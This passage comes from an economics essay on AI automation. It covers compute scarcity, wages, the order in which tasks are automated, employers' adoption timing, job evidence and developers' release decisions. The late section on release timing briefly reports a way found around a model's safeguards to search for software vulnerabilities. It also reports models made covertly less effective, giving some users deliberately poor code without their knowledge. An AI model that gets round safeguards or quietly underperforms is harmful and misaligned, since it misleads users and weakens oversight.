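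Firms can't turn existing capital, such as lorries, into data centres, so Korinek and Suh also consider a case without their simple model's assumption that capital moves freely between tasks. In this case, many tasks suddenly become possible to automate, but there is hardly any compute for them. People keep doing these tasks at first, and each unit of compute earns as much as the labour it replaces. As firms add chips, wages fall until people have left the newly automated tasks. After that, wages rise again, and the return on compute falls until it matches that of other capital. They suggest that the rise of language models may be such a case. If so, high profits on AI chips are a sign that the automation of these tasks is still at an early stage.

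A later model by Korinek and others, presented in Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, suggests that the outcome depends on how fast the economy grows. In the model, wages stay flat or rise by 2030 if AI raises growth to at most twice its normal rate. If growth is faster than ever before, wages and job prospects for knowledge workers get worse, even though society is far richer.

### Physical work

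Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is that tasks that are hard for people can be easy for machines, and vice versa. A computer can add two numbers in one operation, though a person uses a good deal of their brain to do it. Walking over rough ground feels effortless but takes an enormous amount of computation. If the pattern continues to hold, ranking tasks by pay per unit of compute puts much physical work among the last to be automated.

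*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) gives a numerical example. An hour of cognitive work takes 10¹⁴ operations and an hour of physical work takes 10²¹, ten million times as many. The economy needs a billion hours of each per year. Compute starts at 10²² operations per year and grows by about 22% annually, so it is enough for all the cognitive work after 11.5 years, but not for all the physical work until year 92. Workers receive about half of all income during the eighty years between, and none afterward.

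In Restrepo's model, the compute needed for a task, α(ω), varies by task, so Bara is wrong to say that Restrepo assumes it is the same for every task. Bara's contributions are the size of the gap between tasks and the possibility that α is infinite for some essential physical work, meaning that no amount of compute could do it. In that case, workers would keep their share of income permanently, but the world would not have reached AGI by Restrepo's definition.

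The eighty-year figure depends mostly on the assumed slow growth in compute. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run AI models is growing 3.4-fold a year. At that rate, a ten-millionfold gap would close in about 13 years, but growth is unlikely to stay that fast while capacity multiplies by ten million. The size of the gap is also uncertain. Bara cites a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations per second for robot control and uses a figure near the top. At the bottom of the range, physical work would need about 280 times less compute.

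Automating physical work takes robots as well as compute. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, point out that robots are physical objects and can't be copied like software. An insurer that can afford the compute to automate burst-pipe repairs still has to wait for the robots to be built. People may well keep doing physical work for longer as a result, but Bara's dates can't be used to estimate how much longer.

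### How many agents the compute could run

How scarce compute will be depends on how much work each chip can do. Restrepo cites estimates of 10²¹ operations per second for all the world's computers and 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ for a human brain. If machines needed as much computation as brains do, those computers could replace between 1,000 and 100,000 people. Compute would then be so scarce that it would be worth using only for the most valuable work.

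Estimates based on actual AI systems are very different. Epoch AI based its estimate on the memory that manufacturers are likely to ship for AI chips from 2025 through 2027, because memory limits how many chips they can make. Its *Economic impact of AI* estimates that this is enough to run 33 to 171 million agents at once on the most capable models. Because agents can work nights and weekends, Li and Bye (2026) calculate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that they would work as many hours a week as about 140 to 700 million full-time employees. By comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

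DeepSeek V4 Pro needs less compute, so the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents on it. One agent on a leading model therefore uses as much hardware as 11 to 58 DeepSeek agents. Firms that use a leading model for a simple task give up a lot of other work that hardware could do, so scarce compute should push them to pick the model that needs the least compute and is still good enough.

Li and Bye doubt that there will be enough demand. If only 20% of the compute served paying customers at current prices, AI companies would earn $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. If their revenue keeps growing fivefold annually, as it has recently, it will reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. To sell that 20% for $1 trillion, they would have to cut prices to between a fifth and two fifths of today's. In the two-task example, that would lower the price of compute from $30 a unit to between $6 and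 $12, and task B would be well worth automating. Demand for the agents thus depends partly on how much more work would be worth automating at lower prices.

About four months earlier, Epoch AI had been more worried about a shortage. The number of tokens that AI systems process was growing about tenfold a year, three times as fast as the capacity to produce them with a fixed model. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, capacity for agents has since grown faster than Epoch AI had forecast, by a factor of 4.6 in one year, but this is still less than half the growth in tokens. The comparison is rough, because nobody outside the AI companies knows how large the models behind those tokens are. Epoch AI expected that in a shortage the best models would become more expensive, and users unwilling to pay more would switch to smaller ones.

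Forecasts of a shortage and a glut can both be right, because demand may exceed supply at today's prices and then fall behind when the new data centres open. But both comparisons equate hours or tokens with finished work. None of the six models in Hong's tests met the standard for an Epoch AI employee, and adding more copies of them wouldn't change this. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) raised the same reservation a year earlier in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* They estimated that OpenAI alone had enough compute for tens of millions of digital workers, but only on a narrow set of tasks. Other tasks are limited by algorithms rather than compute.

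### Why software came first

Programming is the clearest example of a task that companies began automating early. They have used more and more compute for it since late 2025, when coding agents became popular. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that long agent sessions now make up most of the traffic on commercial AI systems. Epoch AI treats software engineers as the most intensive users of AI, and cites reports that some at Apple may spend up to $300 a day on tokens.

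The wages replaced per unit of compute explain this only in part. Programmers are expensive, and in METR's data, compute cost about 3% of what a person would have cost, so each dollar of compute replaced about $33 of wages. But automating other work can replace at least as much. Suppose somebody who earns $20 an hour takes three minutes to answer a customer's email, which costs $1 in wages. An AI answer of 500 tokens, at $40 per million, costs 2 cents plus a little for reading the email, so each dollar of compute replaces up to $50 of wages.

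Coding agents also use a lot of compute, because they often have to process a large amount of code at once. Epoch AI estimates that a given set of chips produces 40 times fewer output tokens when each request contains 128,000 tokens of input instead of 8,000. If scarce compute had determined the order, short and simple office tasks would have been strong candidates for automation first. For METR's software tasks, wages are 33 times the cost of compute, so the price of compute would have to rise about 33-fold before it was cheaper to have people do them. So far the transition looks more like Restrepo's second case, in which firms automate tasks once they find out how.

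Ease of checking better explains which tasks are automated first. Developers can train a model on programs that come with tests, and employers can use the same tests to find mistakes. Checking also seems to limit automation where agents are most common. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, agents there worked six hours for every hour that employees did. Reading everything their agents wrote would have taken even non-technical employees half their working week.

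When attention is scarcer than compute, a firm should rank tasks by how much automating them saves per minute of checking, after paying for compute. A task that saves $40 and takes ten minutes to check is worth $4 a minute, while one that saves $15 and takes one minute to check is worth $15 a minute. The firm should automate the second task first, even if it needs much more compute. Programs with good tests do very well by this measure.

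Developers' familiarity with a task probably also affects how early it is automated. AI developers are programmers, so they know what a good result looks like, use the product all day and can fix its faults themselves. Wilmers and colleagues found that Anthropic's staff also closed more sales and processed more contracts per person as agents spread through the company. This suggests that other office work can also be automated once somebody has set up the tools, although few employers have staff who know AI systems so well.

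Scientists' use of AI fits this pattern. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* reports on 207,049 sessions with Anthropic's models. Data analysis made up 33.7% of ordinary Claude sessions and 48.1% of sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, compared with an estimated 27.6% of researchers' time. The scientists surveyed thought that coming up with ideas and gathering data mattered more to their results. Data analysis consists largely of writing code, so a tool built for programmers already suits it, although an analysis is harder to check than a program because it can run without errors and still compare the wrong groups. However, sessions don't measure how much work AI replaced, and gathering data often requires work away from a computer.

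Programming is both easy to check and familiar to AI developers, so it is hard to tell which explains why it was automated first. Comparing bookkeeping with research planning would be a better test. Software can check whether accounts balance and match the bank's records, but few AI developers have kept a company's books. Developers plan research projects all the time, but they may need months to learn whether a plan was good. If bookkeeping is automated as fully as programming well before research planning is, ease of checking is probably the main reason programming came first.

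## When an employer should adopt

An employer who could save money by automating a task today might save more by automating it next year. Systems are improving and getting cheaper, so this year's set-up work may be obsolete before it has paid for itself. Rapid progress can therefore slow adoption. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg argued in "On Technological Expectations" (1976) that firms have good reason to put off buying a new technology they expect to improve soon, even when it would already be profitable.

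### Comparing today's system with next year's

Take an insurer that plans three years ahead. Today's system costs $100,000 to set up and saves $60,000 a year after running and review costs. Next year's system will cost $50,000 to set up and save $100,000 a year. If the insurer treats a dollar saved in the third year as equal to a dollar saved now, its choices are:

| Choice | Savings over three years | Set-up costs | Gain |
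|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt now and keep the system | $180,000 | $100,000 | $80,000 |
| Adopt now and switch next year | $260,000 | $150,000 | $110,000 |
| Wait until next year | $200,000 | $50,000 | $150,000 |

All three choices make money, so an insurer that asks only whether today's system would pay for itself will adopt it. It will then end up $40,000 to $70,000 worse off than if it had waited.

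If the insurer is going to switch anyway, today's system is only a stopgap. It saves $60,000 in its single year and costs $100,000, and this loss of $40,000 is the whole difference between switching and waiting. A stopgap is worth setting up only if

S < s × T

where S is its set-up cost, s the saving per year and T the number of years before something better replaces it. If better systems came out every six months instead of every year, the most the insurer should pay for a stopgap would fall from $60,000 to $30,000.

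If each set-up costs only $5,000, adopting now and switching later gains $250,000, while waiting gains $195,000, because the stopgap pays for itself in a month.

The insurer may also be able to reuse some of its work. Suppose $45,000 of the original $100,000 pays for connecting the policy files and collecting old claims for testing, which next year's system would also need. Switching would then cost $5,000 instead of $50,000, and adopting now would gain the insurer $155,000, slightly more than waiting.

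Next year's system may be late, or its developer may not release it. An insurer that had waited would then have to set up today's system a year late and would gain $20,000 instead of $80,000. With the original costs, waiting is better on average only if the chance of getting the better system next year is above 60%.

### Full deployment, a pilot or waiting

An employer can also try out a system on a small scale before committing to it. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, compares this option with full deployment and waiting in a model that covers two years. The firm's yearly saving is

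A × k × m

where A is how much the task matters, k is the firm's own know-how and m is how good the available technology is. Know-how includes usable data, staff who can judge the results and a plan for unusual cases. A firm can't get it just by waiting for a better model.

- With full deployment, the firm pays the whole set-up cost at once, saves money in both years and learns from using the system. But its installation captures only a share ρ of the second year's technical improvement. The share is low if the firm has built everything around one supplier's model, and high if it can easily swap models.
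- With a pilot, the firm pays a smaller cost and saves nothing in the first year, but it gains know-how. In the second year it sees the new technology and deploys it only if that pays.
- With waiting, the firm spends nothing and learns nothing, and has the same choice in the second year.

Now let next year's technology turn out slightly better than expected. A firm that waited benefits in proportion to its know-how k, but only if it goes on to adopt, which happens with probability P. A firm that deployed benefits in proportion to its greater know-how, k + d, but captures only the share ρ. Faster progress therefore makes waiting more attractive relative to full deployment when

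k × P > ρ × (k + d)

If firms learned nothing from use, d would be zero and the condition would simplify to P > ρ. In Tewari's numerical example, k is 0.8 and d is 0.2. If the installation captures 20% of the improvement, faster progress favours waiting whenever the firm is more than 25% likely to adopt next year. Faster progress never favours waiting if the installation captures 80%.

To put the example in dollars, let full set-up cost $100,000. Today's system then saves $40,000 a year. A pilot costs $6,000 and increases the firm's know-how by half. The gains, to the nearest thousand dollars, are:

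| Expected technology next year (today = 1) | Share of improvement captured | Full deployment | Pilot | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 20% | −$5,000 | $6,000 | $1,000 |
| 1.8 | 80% | $18,000 | $6,000 | $1,000 |
| 2.4 | 20% | $1,000 | $36,000 | $8,000 |
| 2.4 | 90% | $47,000 | $36,000 | $8,000 |

For a firm whose installation captures 20% of the improvement, faster progress turns full deployment from a loss into a small gain. But it also raises the gain from a pilot to about six times what it was, so the firm has more reason than before to delay committing to full deployment.

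Tewari also proves that greater uncertainty about progress strengthens the case for piloting and waiting, as long as average progress stays the same. A firm that hasn't committed can turn down a disappointing system and still profit from an unexpectedly good one.

A pilot is better than waiting only if the know-how it creates raises next year's expected gain by more than the pilot costs. An insurer that runs a pilot on 500 old claims might learn which documents a system needs, how to score its decisions and which claims to send to a handler. That knowledge stays useful when the model changes, whereas a polished demonstration built around one model's current interface may produce no lasting know-how.

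Tewari's numbers are invented, and they favor pilots. In this example, the firm learns twice as much from a small pilot as from a year of full deployment. If it learned the same amount from each, the pilot would lose about $2,000 at the slower rate of progress, and a firm whose installation captured 20% of the improvement should wait.

The model also leaves out the option of deploying now and paying again to replace the system later, which is the best choice in the three-year example when set-up is cheap. This omission matters little when set-up costs $100,000, but it makes the model a poor guide to systems that an employer can set up in an afternoon.

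### How general systems change the decision

A general system that needs only written instructions might cost $500 to set up, as in the earlier example. If it saved the insurer $60,000 a year, it would pay for itself in about three days. Waiting for something better would make sense only if the insurer expected to replace the system within those three days. So if AGI makes set-up this cheap, it also removes most of the reason to wait.

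Before AGI arrives, expecting it discourages employers from automating. Suppose a custom system costs $1 million and saves $400,000 a year, so it pays for itself in two and a half years. An employer who expects a general system to take over the task in two years would expect to lose $200,000 by building the custom one. Svanberg and colleagues assumed that firms would use their vision systems for five years, so $1,765,000 of engineering comes to $353,000 a year. Over two years it would come to $882,500 a year, and far fewer tasks would be worth automating. An employer who expects the general system too early would still hold off, and would forgo $400,000 in savings for every year it is late.

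Even when set-up is cheap, some parts of adoption are hard to reverse. Most of the savings are wages, so they appear only when the employer pays for fewer hours of work. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) point out in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* that dismissing people is expensive, lowers morale, and loses the knowledge that the remaining staff need to use AI well. Most employers can avoid this by not replacing people who leave. If 15% of an insurer's claims handlers leave each year, the insurer can shrink the team by a third in about two and a half years without dismissing anyone, and it can start hiring again if the system works less well than expected. Its payroll would fall slowly even if it adopted the system immediately.

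Some employers seem to have cut staff before putting AI to use. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey of more than 1,000 executives, of whom 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI and only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they had already put to use. Some of the first group may have wanted to cut costs anyway. In another survey they cite, 59% of US hiring managers admitted to emphasising AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes, because it sounds better than financial trouble.

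### How fast employers would adopt a human-level system

In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, a 2024 essay in *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that adoption will be sudden. He expected the AI systems of the next few years to need "tons of schlep", meaning tedious work to change procedures and build software around them. A later system would be a "drop-in remote worker" that could join a company like a new employee, use the same programs, message colleagues and work alone for weeks. If employers needed three years to fit the earlier systems into their work and the remote worker arrived after two, many would never finish fitting them in. The economic value of AI could then jump, which he compares to a sonic boom.

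Aschenbrenner's argument is about how long integration takes, and it doesn't depend on anyone waiting on purpose. The stopgap rule gives employers a reason to wait, which would make the jump larger. But companies did not wait in programming, where they widely adopted coding agents that still needed a lot of supervision. Aschenbrenner also granted that regulation and other choices by society could slow adoption in medicine and law.

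Dwarkesh Patel also compares AI with a new employee, but he does so to explain why adoption has been slow so far. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he calls the slow-diffusion explanation "cope", an excuse for systems that lack the necessary abilities. He argues that a truly human-level system would be easier to take on than a person because it could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes. Hiring people is also risky because employers can't easily tell who is good, whereas every copy of a proven system would be equally good.

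Patel quotes the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who asks how skilled and enterprising immigrants find a place in the economy straight away, and notes that AGI could do the same things. The comparison depends on a demanding definition of AGI. In *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re*, Byrnes (2025) uses the term for a system that can do on its own what ambitious adults do, such as founding companies and learning new skills, and says that it doesn't exist yet. Such a system would look for work that needs doing and wouldn't depend on an employer to find a use for it.

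Adopting human-level AI is only partly like hiring a capable colleague. Foreign-trained doctors are often as capable as local ones but usually have to requalify before they can practise. A company can take on one new colleague without changing much, but an insurer that replaces 200 claims handlers has to reorganise, however good each replacement is. Somebody has to decide who answers for wrong decisions, how complaints reach a person and what the remaining managers do. Human-level systems could do much of this planning and write the software to connect themselves, but they couldn't issue any licence the work requires.

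Narayanan and Kapoor think such obstacles are the main limit on how quickly AI is adopted. In their guide to the view they call AI as Normal Technology, they argue that AI's economic effects will be gradual even if its abilities advance rapidly, because better abilities don't remove the obstacles to using them. Developers have to turn models into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to change. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

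Narayanan and Kapoor describe software engineering as a sandwich. People decide what to build, write it, then check it and answer for the result. AI has reduced the work in the middle layer but left the other two largely intact. They don't expect better systems to change this pattern much. They argue that once AI can make a certain kind of decision, competitors can use AI to make it too, so human judgement moves on to harder decisions. Law and social norms can also keep people accountable for the result.

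Deciding what to build is a cognitive task, so AGI could do it, including the harder decisions that people had moved on to. Accountability doesn't depend on ability, so a country could still require a person to approve every refusal of an insurance claim, even if the person never improved a decision. But this would be a political choice, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that their view is as much a prescription as a prediction. If a neighbouring country dropped the requirement and its insurers became much cheaper, the first country would find it harder to keep.

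Employers who wait may also slow the progress they are waiting for. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* summarises an argument from the original essay on AI as normal technology, that each generation of AI can come only after the previous one is widely used. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gives self-driving cars as an example of a technology that had to learn by doing and took decades. If progress depends on use in this way, every insurer would prefer to let the others go first. Patel's essay suggests that this problem may be small, because the first thousand copies of a system in a job will learn far more than the next thousand. If so, a few early adopters might be enough to keep progress going.

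### Telling the explanations apart

Slow adoption of current systems can't settle the dispute, because both sides expect it. Tawil's chart of the debate, published by the Carnegie Endowment in 2026, lists both the brittleness of AI systems and friction within organisations as reasons for slow adoption. Patel would emphasise brittleness, while Narayanan and Kapoor would emphasise friction.

Their predictions differ once a system can do a whole job. The most informative measurement would be how long it takes half of similar companies to use a system for a job after a trial inside a real company shows that it does the job as well as an experienced employee, at a lower total cost. Patel and Byrnes should expect a delay of months, and Narayanan and Kapoor one of many years. Aschenbrenner should also expect a short delay, with adoption jumping in many occupations at about the same time.

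Patel has proposed revenue as a simpler test. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and he thinks companies would spend trillions on AI if it could do that work. In December 2025 he estimated that AI developers' revenue was four orders of magnitude below those wages. The gap has since narrowed a lot. Li and Bye project revenue of $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027, growing fivefold each year, which implies roughly $200 billion a year at the end of 2026.

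But revenue depends on price as well as use. In METR's software tests, a successful run cost about 3% as much as paying a person. If competition brought the price of AI down to that level, replacing $30 trillion of knowledge work would bring in only $900 billion. Revenue could therefore stay well below Patel's trillions even if companies had adopted AI for everything.

Comparing employers that face different obstacles would be a better check. If a system spreads within months among new companies in lightly regulated work but takes years in hospitals and old insurers, then organisations and laws are slowing it down. If it spreads slowly everywhere, even among business owners who don't need anyone's approval, it probably can't do the job as well as the trial suggested.

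Narayanan and Kapoor plan to build an early warning system that records when AI agents become capable enough to have large effects in particular fields. They accept that their view will face a much harder test once agents reach that point. Epoch AI's tests of professional work suggest that agents hadn't reached it by November 2026.

### Adoption and jobs in the United States

Use of AI at work has spread quickly but is often shallow. Esposito and Zhang cite surveys in which the share of employed adults who use generative AI for their job rose from 33% in mid-2024 to 45% in the second quarter of 2026. Computers did not reach that level at work until the early 1990s, about sixteen years after the first mass-market models. Employers are further behind, with 24% of US firms using AI in October 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that, around the beginning of the year, 57% of firms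 with AI used it in three or fewer business areas, most often sales and marketing. These firms may be sensibly running pilots, or they may be failing to follow up on them.

Esposito and Zhang looked for effects of language models on jobs across 72 US industries. Between late 2022 and early 2026, workplaces that already existed when ChatGPT came out had a net job loss equal to 13.6% of 2019 employment. The pace was no faster than in the three years before, and new workplaces more than made up for the loss. The loss was 14.7% in industries one standard deviation more exposed to language models than average and 12.5% in industries one standard deviation less exposed, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Highly exposed industries also didn't gain more jobs at new workplaces than less exposed ones.

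Esposito and Zhang interpreted this result using the employment model that contains their cost rule. In their model, a sudden 50% improvement in the efficiency of AI would immediately reduce paid hours by about 4.6%, a drop that the payroll data rule out. If the same improvement spread over seven years, hours would never fall by more than about 0.25%. A dip that small wouldn't show up in the data, so the result is equally consistent with slow adoption and with no effect. The result also covers only the AI systems of those years, so it is weak evidence of how employers would respond to AGI.

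Studies of narrower groups do find changes. Esposito and Zhang cite a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations. Slower hiring would also be consistent with employers reducing staff through turnover. But the cause is disputed. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, cites two papers that found hiring in exposed occupations began to fall before ChatGPT's release, after US monetary policy changed. When the original researchers controlled for other causes, the fall among young workers was noticeable only from 2024. AI is a more plausible cause by then, since more companies were using it and it could do more.

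New firms may adopt AI faster than old ones because they have no existing procedures to change. Esposito and Zhang cite two studies of industries where AI can do more of the relevant tasks. One found that the formation of new firms rose by more than 10%, and the other found that it rose by about 20% and that the new firms were smaller. As computers spread, firms founded in 1978 or later came to account for 42% of US payroll jobs by 1998. If AI follows the same pattern, competition from new firms could limit how long established employers can delay adopting it.

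### Output and employment among programmers

Software engineering is a useful test because AI is most advanced there and regulation is light. Narayanan and Kapoor report that employment of US software engineers is still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than Federal Reserve economists estimate it would have grown without AI. New York State asks companies that announce mass layoffs whether AI was a reason, but by late May 2026 only one company had said yes, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. Companies fill in this form themselves and may have reasons not to report AI's role, but the form would not show slower hiring in any case.

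Software engineers have adopted AI exceptionally fast, as Narayanan and Kapoor note, but the amount of finished software has grown much less than the amount of code. Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code. In Narayanan and Kapoor's summary of the study, AI agents increased lines of code about eightfold but software releases by only 30%. According to a September 2026 MIT Sloan article, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, downloads did not rise to match.

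A rough calculation shows how both numbers could be right. If writing code takes up a share x of the work on a release and AI makes it eight times faster, output rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − x + x/8)

This equals 1.3 when x is about 26%. In earlier studies that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time writing code, so 26% is plausible. Even if AI then wrote all code instantly, releases would rise by only 36% over the original level. The calculation assumes that producing eight times as many lines means finishing the coding eight times as fast, which is doubtful because agents often write more code than a task needs.

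Narayanan and Kapoor see the 30% as evidence for their sandwich, in which people still decide what to build and answer for the result. Patel could reply that people still do this work because agents aren't yet good enough at it. If releases stay near the 36% limit even after agents become as good as experienced engineers at planning and testing, Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about software. But if releases rise far above that limit, better systems can automate the outer layers too.

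## When a developer should release

Employers can adopt only systems that developers have released, and a developer may have reasons to hold back a finished model. If its new model is better than anything on sale and its rivals' release dates are fixed, the developer loses sales with each week of delay, but it also has more compute for research and more time to make the model hard to misuse.

### How much of the wage bill a seller could keep

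Total pay for cognitive work roughly sets the size of the market for automating it. If America's 100 million or so knowledge workers earn an average of $80,000 a year, which is a guess, their pay comes to $8 trillion a year. The market could grow beyond this, because people may buy more of a service once it is cheap. But a seller can't charge an employer more for automating a task than the employer saves by it.

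For the burst-pipe claims, that charge could be as high as $22 a decision. A handler working alone costs the insurer $30 a claim. With AI, the insurer spends $4 on set-up and $4 on checking, so it would pay up to $22 for the decision, which costs the seller 50 cents in compute. If a rival sold a weaker system for 50 cents a decision, and each decision took 15 minutes to check instead of six, the insurer's total cost with that system would be $14.50 a claim. The leading developer could then charge at most $6.50.

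| Competing system | Highest price per claim | Seller's profit | Share of the gain from automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $22.00 | $21.50 | 100% |
| Weaker, sold at cost | $6.50 | $6.00 | 28% |
| Equally good, sold at cost | $0.50 | $0.00 | 0% |

If the new model could take over a tenth of American cognitive work, and burst-pipe claims were typical of that work, employers would pay up to about $590 billion a year for it with no competing system, $170 billion with a weaker competitor and $13 billion with an equally good one. The developer would collect much less in its first few months because adoption takes time, but most of what it could earn would still depend on having a better model than its competitors.

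A developer can sometimes keep charging more for a better model after cheaper ones appear. PitchBook's *Anthropic is winning on value not price* (2026) compares models by cost per completed task, including the cost of failed attempts. Suppose the better model costs $4 an attempt and succeeds 90% of the time, while a rival costs $1 and succeeds 30% of the time. Counting only model fees, the rival is cheaper, at $3.33 per success against $4.44. But if checking each attempt takes $4 of somebody's time, the better model costs $8.89 per success and the rival $16.67.

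But many customers don't need the best model. The investor Tom Tunguz examined usage on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many developers' models. Between November 2025 and May 2026, models scoring within 10% of the week's best accounted for only about 15% to 18% of the usage he could match to a score.

### The weeks of premium prices

Dean Ball, who helped write the White House's AI Action Plan, argued in June 2026 that developers recover much of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. He wrote that "every week of delay is eating into the narrow window" in which developers can cover their costs (quoted in Willison, 2026).

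The original article, FAI's *What Should Be Done* (2026), criticises the US government for holding models back and doesn't advise developers on their own schedules. Ball also had an interest in the question, since FAI's *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026) had announced his new job eight days earlier. His point about timing still applies when a developer chooses to delay.

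Suppose the new model earns premium profits of $200 million a week until a rival matches it 20 weeks from now. If the developer releases it today, it earns $4 billion in that time. If it waits six weeks, it earns $2.8 billion. The delay forfeits $1.2 billion, or 30% of the premium period. In general, a delay of d weeks forfeits a share

d / T

of a premium period that would have lasted T weeks.

The loss is greater if sales build up gradually. If weekly profits grow in proportion to the time since release, the six-week delay costs the developer about half the premium profits, because 14 weeks of sales bring in only (14/20)², or 49%, of what 20 weeks would. The developer loses less if it uses the delay to improve the model. If rivals need 26 weeks from today to match the improved model, the developer still gets its full 20 weeks at premium prices.

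Twenty weeks is a plausible length for a lead. Tunguz puts the median gap between large advances at the frontier at about 3.5 months, or 15 weeks. A six-week delay would use up 40% of a 15-week lead. The Chinese developer DeepSeek said in April 2026 that its V4 model was three to six months behind the leading ones, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. Several cheaper competitors can also arrive within days of each other. In July, Meta, SpaceX and the Chinese company Moonshot released competitive low-priced models within eight days, according to Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment*.

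The cost of training doesn't by itself favour an early release, because a developer that has spent $1 billion on a model can't get the money back by releasing it in June rather than August. The cost matters if the developer needs revenue to pay for the next model. Tamay Besiroglu (2026) says that staying ahead typically requires spending more on additional compute than existing models earn. Investors can cover the difference, but only if they expect large sales later. Ball makes the related point that nobody builds a $100 billion data centre to serve a hundred companies chosen by the government.

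Premium prices don't always start at release, either. When Google opened its Gemini 4 Carbon model to paying developers in November 2026, it charged $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, with both prices due to double on December 1 (Keverenge 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*). Google may have wanted to attract customers first and earn more from them later. For a developer with that plan, the main drawback of waiting is that customers sign up with a competitor.

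### What a developer gains by waiting

Chips that serve customers can't run experiments at the same time. Running 100,000 chips for six weeks provides about 100 million chip-hours. If customers would pay $10 per chip-hour, the developer gives up $1 billion by using the chips for research. If each week of premium profits from the next model is worth $200 million, the research is worth it only if it brings that model forward by more than five weeks.

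But withholding the new model may not free many of those chips, because customers can keep using the old one. A developer that needs more compute for research can instead release the new model at a high price. Customers with the most valuable work will pay, and the rest will use less compute.

A strong model may also be most valuable as a tool for the developer's own staff. Staff can still use the model once it is on sale, so internal use is a reason to delay release only if staff and customers would compete for chips, or if selling the model would give rivals the same help.

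Rivals can get that help by using the model in their own research. They can also train their models on its answers, a technique called distillation. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of trying to extract Claude's abilities through almost 29 million exchanges. If copying lets rivals match the model after 16 weeks instead of 20, the developer loses four weeks of premium profits. Never releasing the model would prevent the copying but also give up the other 16 weeks of profits.

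Restricting how a model is used is therefore often a better answer to copying than delaying its release. Anthropic tried this in June 2026, when it made its new Claude models less effective at helping people develop frontier language models. The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) points out that users couldn't see when this was happening. A customer building an ordinary AI product might get deliberately poor code and not know why.

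Misuse is a stronger reason to wait, but a model that can help attackers break into computers will be just as dangerous in six weeks unless the developer improves its safeguards or defenders fix the flaws the model can find. Suppose six weeks of work on safeguards would cut the chance of an incident costing the developer $10 billion from 15% to 2%. The expected saving is $1.3 billion, slightly more than the $1.2 billion in profits lost by waiting. Much of the damage from an attack would fall on other people, so a developer that counts only its own losses will tend to release too early.

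An early release can also cost a developer sales, as happened with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026. Amazon reportedly found a way around its safeguards that let it search for software vulnerabilities. On June 12 the US government barred non-citizens from using the model, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it couldn't tell which users were citizens. Access returned on July 1, after 19 days. If two more weeks of testing before release had prevented this, waiting would have cost less than the suspension did. But testing might not have been enough, because the company and the government may have disagreed about what was acceptable. Anthropic considered the flaw narrow and said that the model gave attackers no more help than others already on sale.

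### Whether research is worth more than sales

If a chip-hour spent on research were worth far more than one sold to customers, a developer should keep most of its compute for itself. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that automating work across the economy would create more value than automating research. They estimate that research and development spending caused only about 20% of the growth in US labour productivity since 1988. The US spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour. They also estimate that 10% more labour would raise output by about 6%, roughly five times as much as 10% more research would.

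They also think AI will take over research later than many ordinary jobs. They judged that only six of 14 tasks that medical scientists do can be done by abstract reasoning alone. The others include handling toxic materials and directing studies. A system that could do all 14 tasks could already do a great deal of routine work.

These estimates cover every kind of research across a whole economy, whereas a developer has to decide how to use its next chip-hour. Critics reply that AI research may be among the first kinds of work AI can take over. It needs little physical labour and faces little regulation. Researchers can also tolerate many failed ideas to get one good one, and their salaries are high enough to justify an expensive system. Most importantly, a better model can help build its successor, so the gains may compound.

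Suppose a new model normally takes 20 weeks to develop, and each model makes research 50% faster than the previous one did. The next three models take 13.3, 8.9 and 5.9 weeks, or about 28 weeks in total instead of 60. If research instead stays 50% faster than it was originally, they take 40 weeks. The developer's lead keeps growing if the speed-ups compound, so starting early is worth losing six weeks of sales. If they don't compound, selling may well be the better use of the chips.

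Erdil and Barnett consider the second case more likely because research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need compute. A standard formula for combining two inputs shows how much this could matter. If E is research effort and C is compute, both measured relative to today, and they count equally, the speed of research is

(½E^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

where σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input can replace the other. Let AI multiply research effort by 100 while compute stays the same. As σ approaches 1, research becomes 10 times as fast, and further effort keeps making it faster. If σ is 0.7, research becomes only 3.7 times as fast, and no amount of effort can make it more than about five times as fast. Erdil and Barnett cite 0.7 as an estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing. They say that there is no good estimate for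 AI research.

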